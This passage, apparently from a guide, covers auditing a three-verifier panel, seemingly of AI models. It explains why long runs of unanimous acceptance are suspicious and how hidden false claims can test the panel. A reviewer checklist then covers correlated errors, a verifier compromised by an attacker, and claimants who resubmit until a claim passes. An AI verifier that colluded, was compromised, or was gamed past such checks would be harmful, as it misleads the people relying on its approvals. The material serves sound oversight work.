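After 20 unanimous acceptances, the latest claim is about 480 times as likely to be false as the first, even though both received the same votes.

A run of unanimous acceptances is less suspicious if a working panel is often unanimous. If the joint test and earlier use show that all three verifiers normally accept 85% of submissions, 20 unanimous acceptances in a row raise the probability of a fault only to about 2.5%. The company therefore needs its own baseline for each type of claim. It can also find out quickly whether the panel is faulty by submitting a hidden false claim, which the faulty panel would always accept unanimously and a working one rarely would.

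Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an ancient Jewish law that acquitted any defendant whom all the judges condemned. Their model supports the rule for a court of 23 judges. A panel of three shouldn't copy it, because three working verifiers with these error rates unanimously accept 73% of true claims.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

A reviewer should ask for the underlying records and recount at least one reported result from the original votes. The joint counts on false claims are the best place to start, because without them the company has no measured false acceptance rate, even if it answers the other questions well.

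| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did all three verifiers judge the same claim? | The exact wording, and the same evidence-package digest in all three vote records |
| Did they vote without seeing each other's votes? | Time-stamped votes and the full text that each verifier received |
| How often does the panel accept false claims? | Counts of every vote pattern on false test claims, with the number of claims and the 95% upper limit |
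| How often does it fail to accept true claims? | The same counts for true claims, including abstentions and timeouts |
| Who established the right answers? | The source of each label, and proof that the people who checked it hadn't seen the votes |
| Do the test claims resemble those in use? | The sampling method, results by claim type, and separate results for hostile claims |
| Why did the company choose this quorum? | The assumed costs and share of false submissions, and a record showing that the choice came before the final test |
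| What could make two verifiers err together? | For each pair, a list of shared models, instructions, sources, tools, providers and links to the claimant |
| What could one compromised verifier do? | The panel's error rates with one vote under an attacker's control, and a list of who can use each signing key |
| Can a claimant keep trying until a claim passes? | The log of all attempts, including withdrawn ones, and the rules for resubmission |
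| Did the company act on what the verifiers approved? | A digest of the files it released that matches the digest in the votes |
| Is the test still valid? | The models, prompts and sources at the time of the test and today, and the expiry date |
| Would anyone notice if the panel got worse? | Results on hidden claims, split rates by claim type, audit findings, and what the company did after the last alarm |
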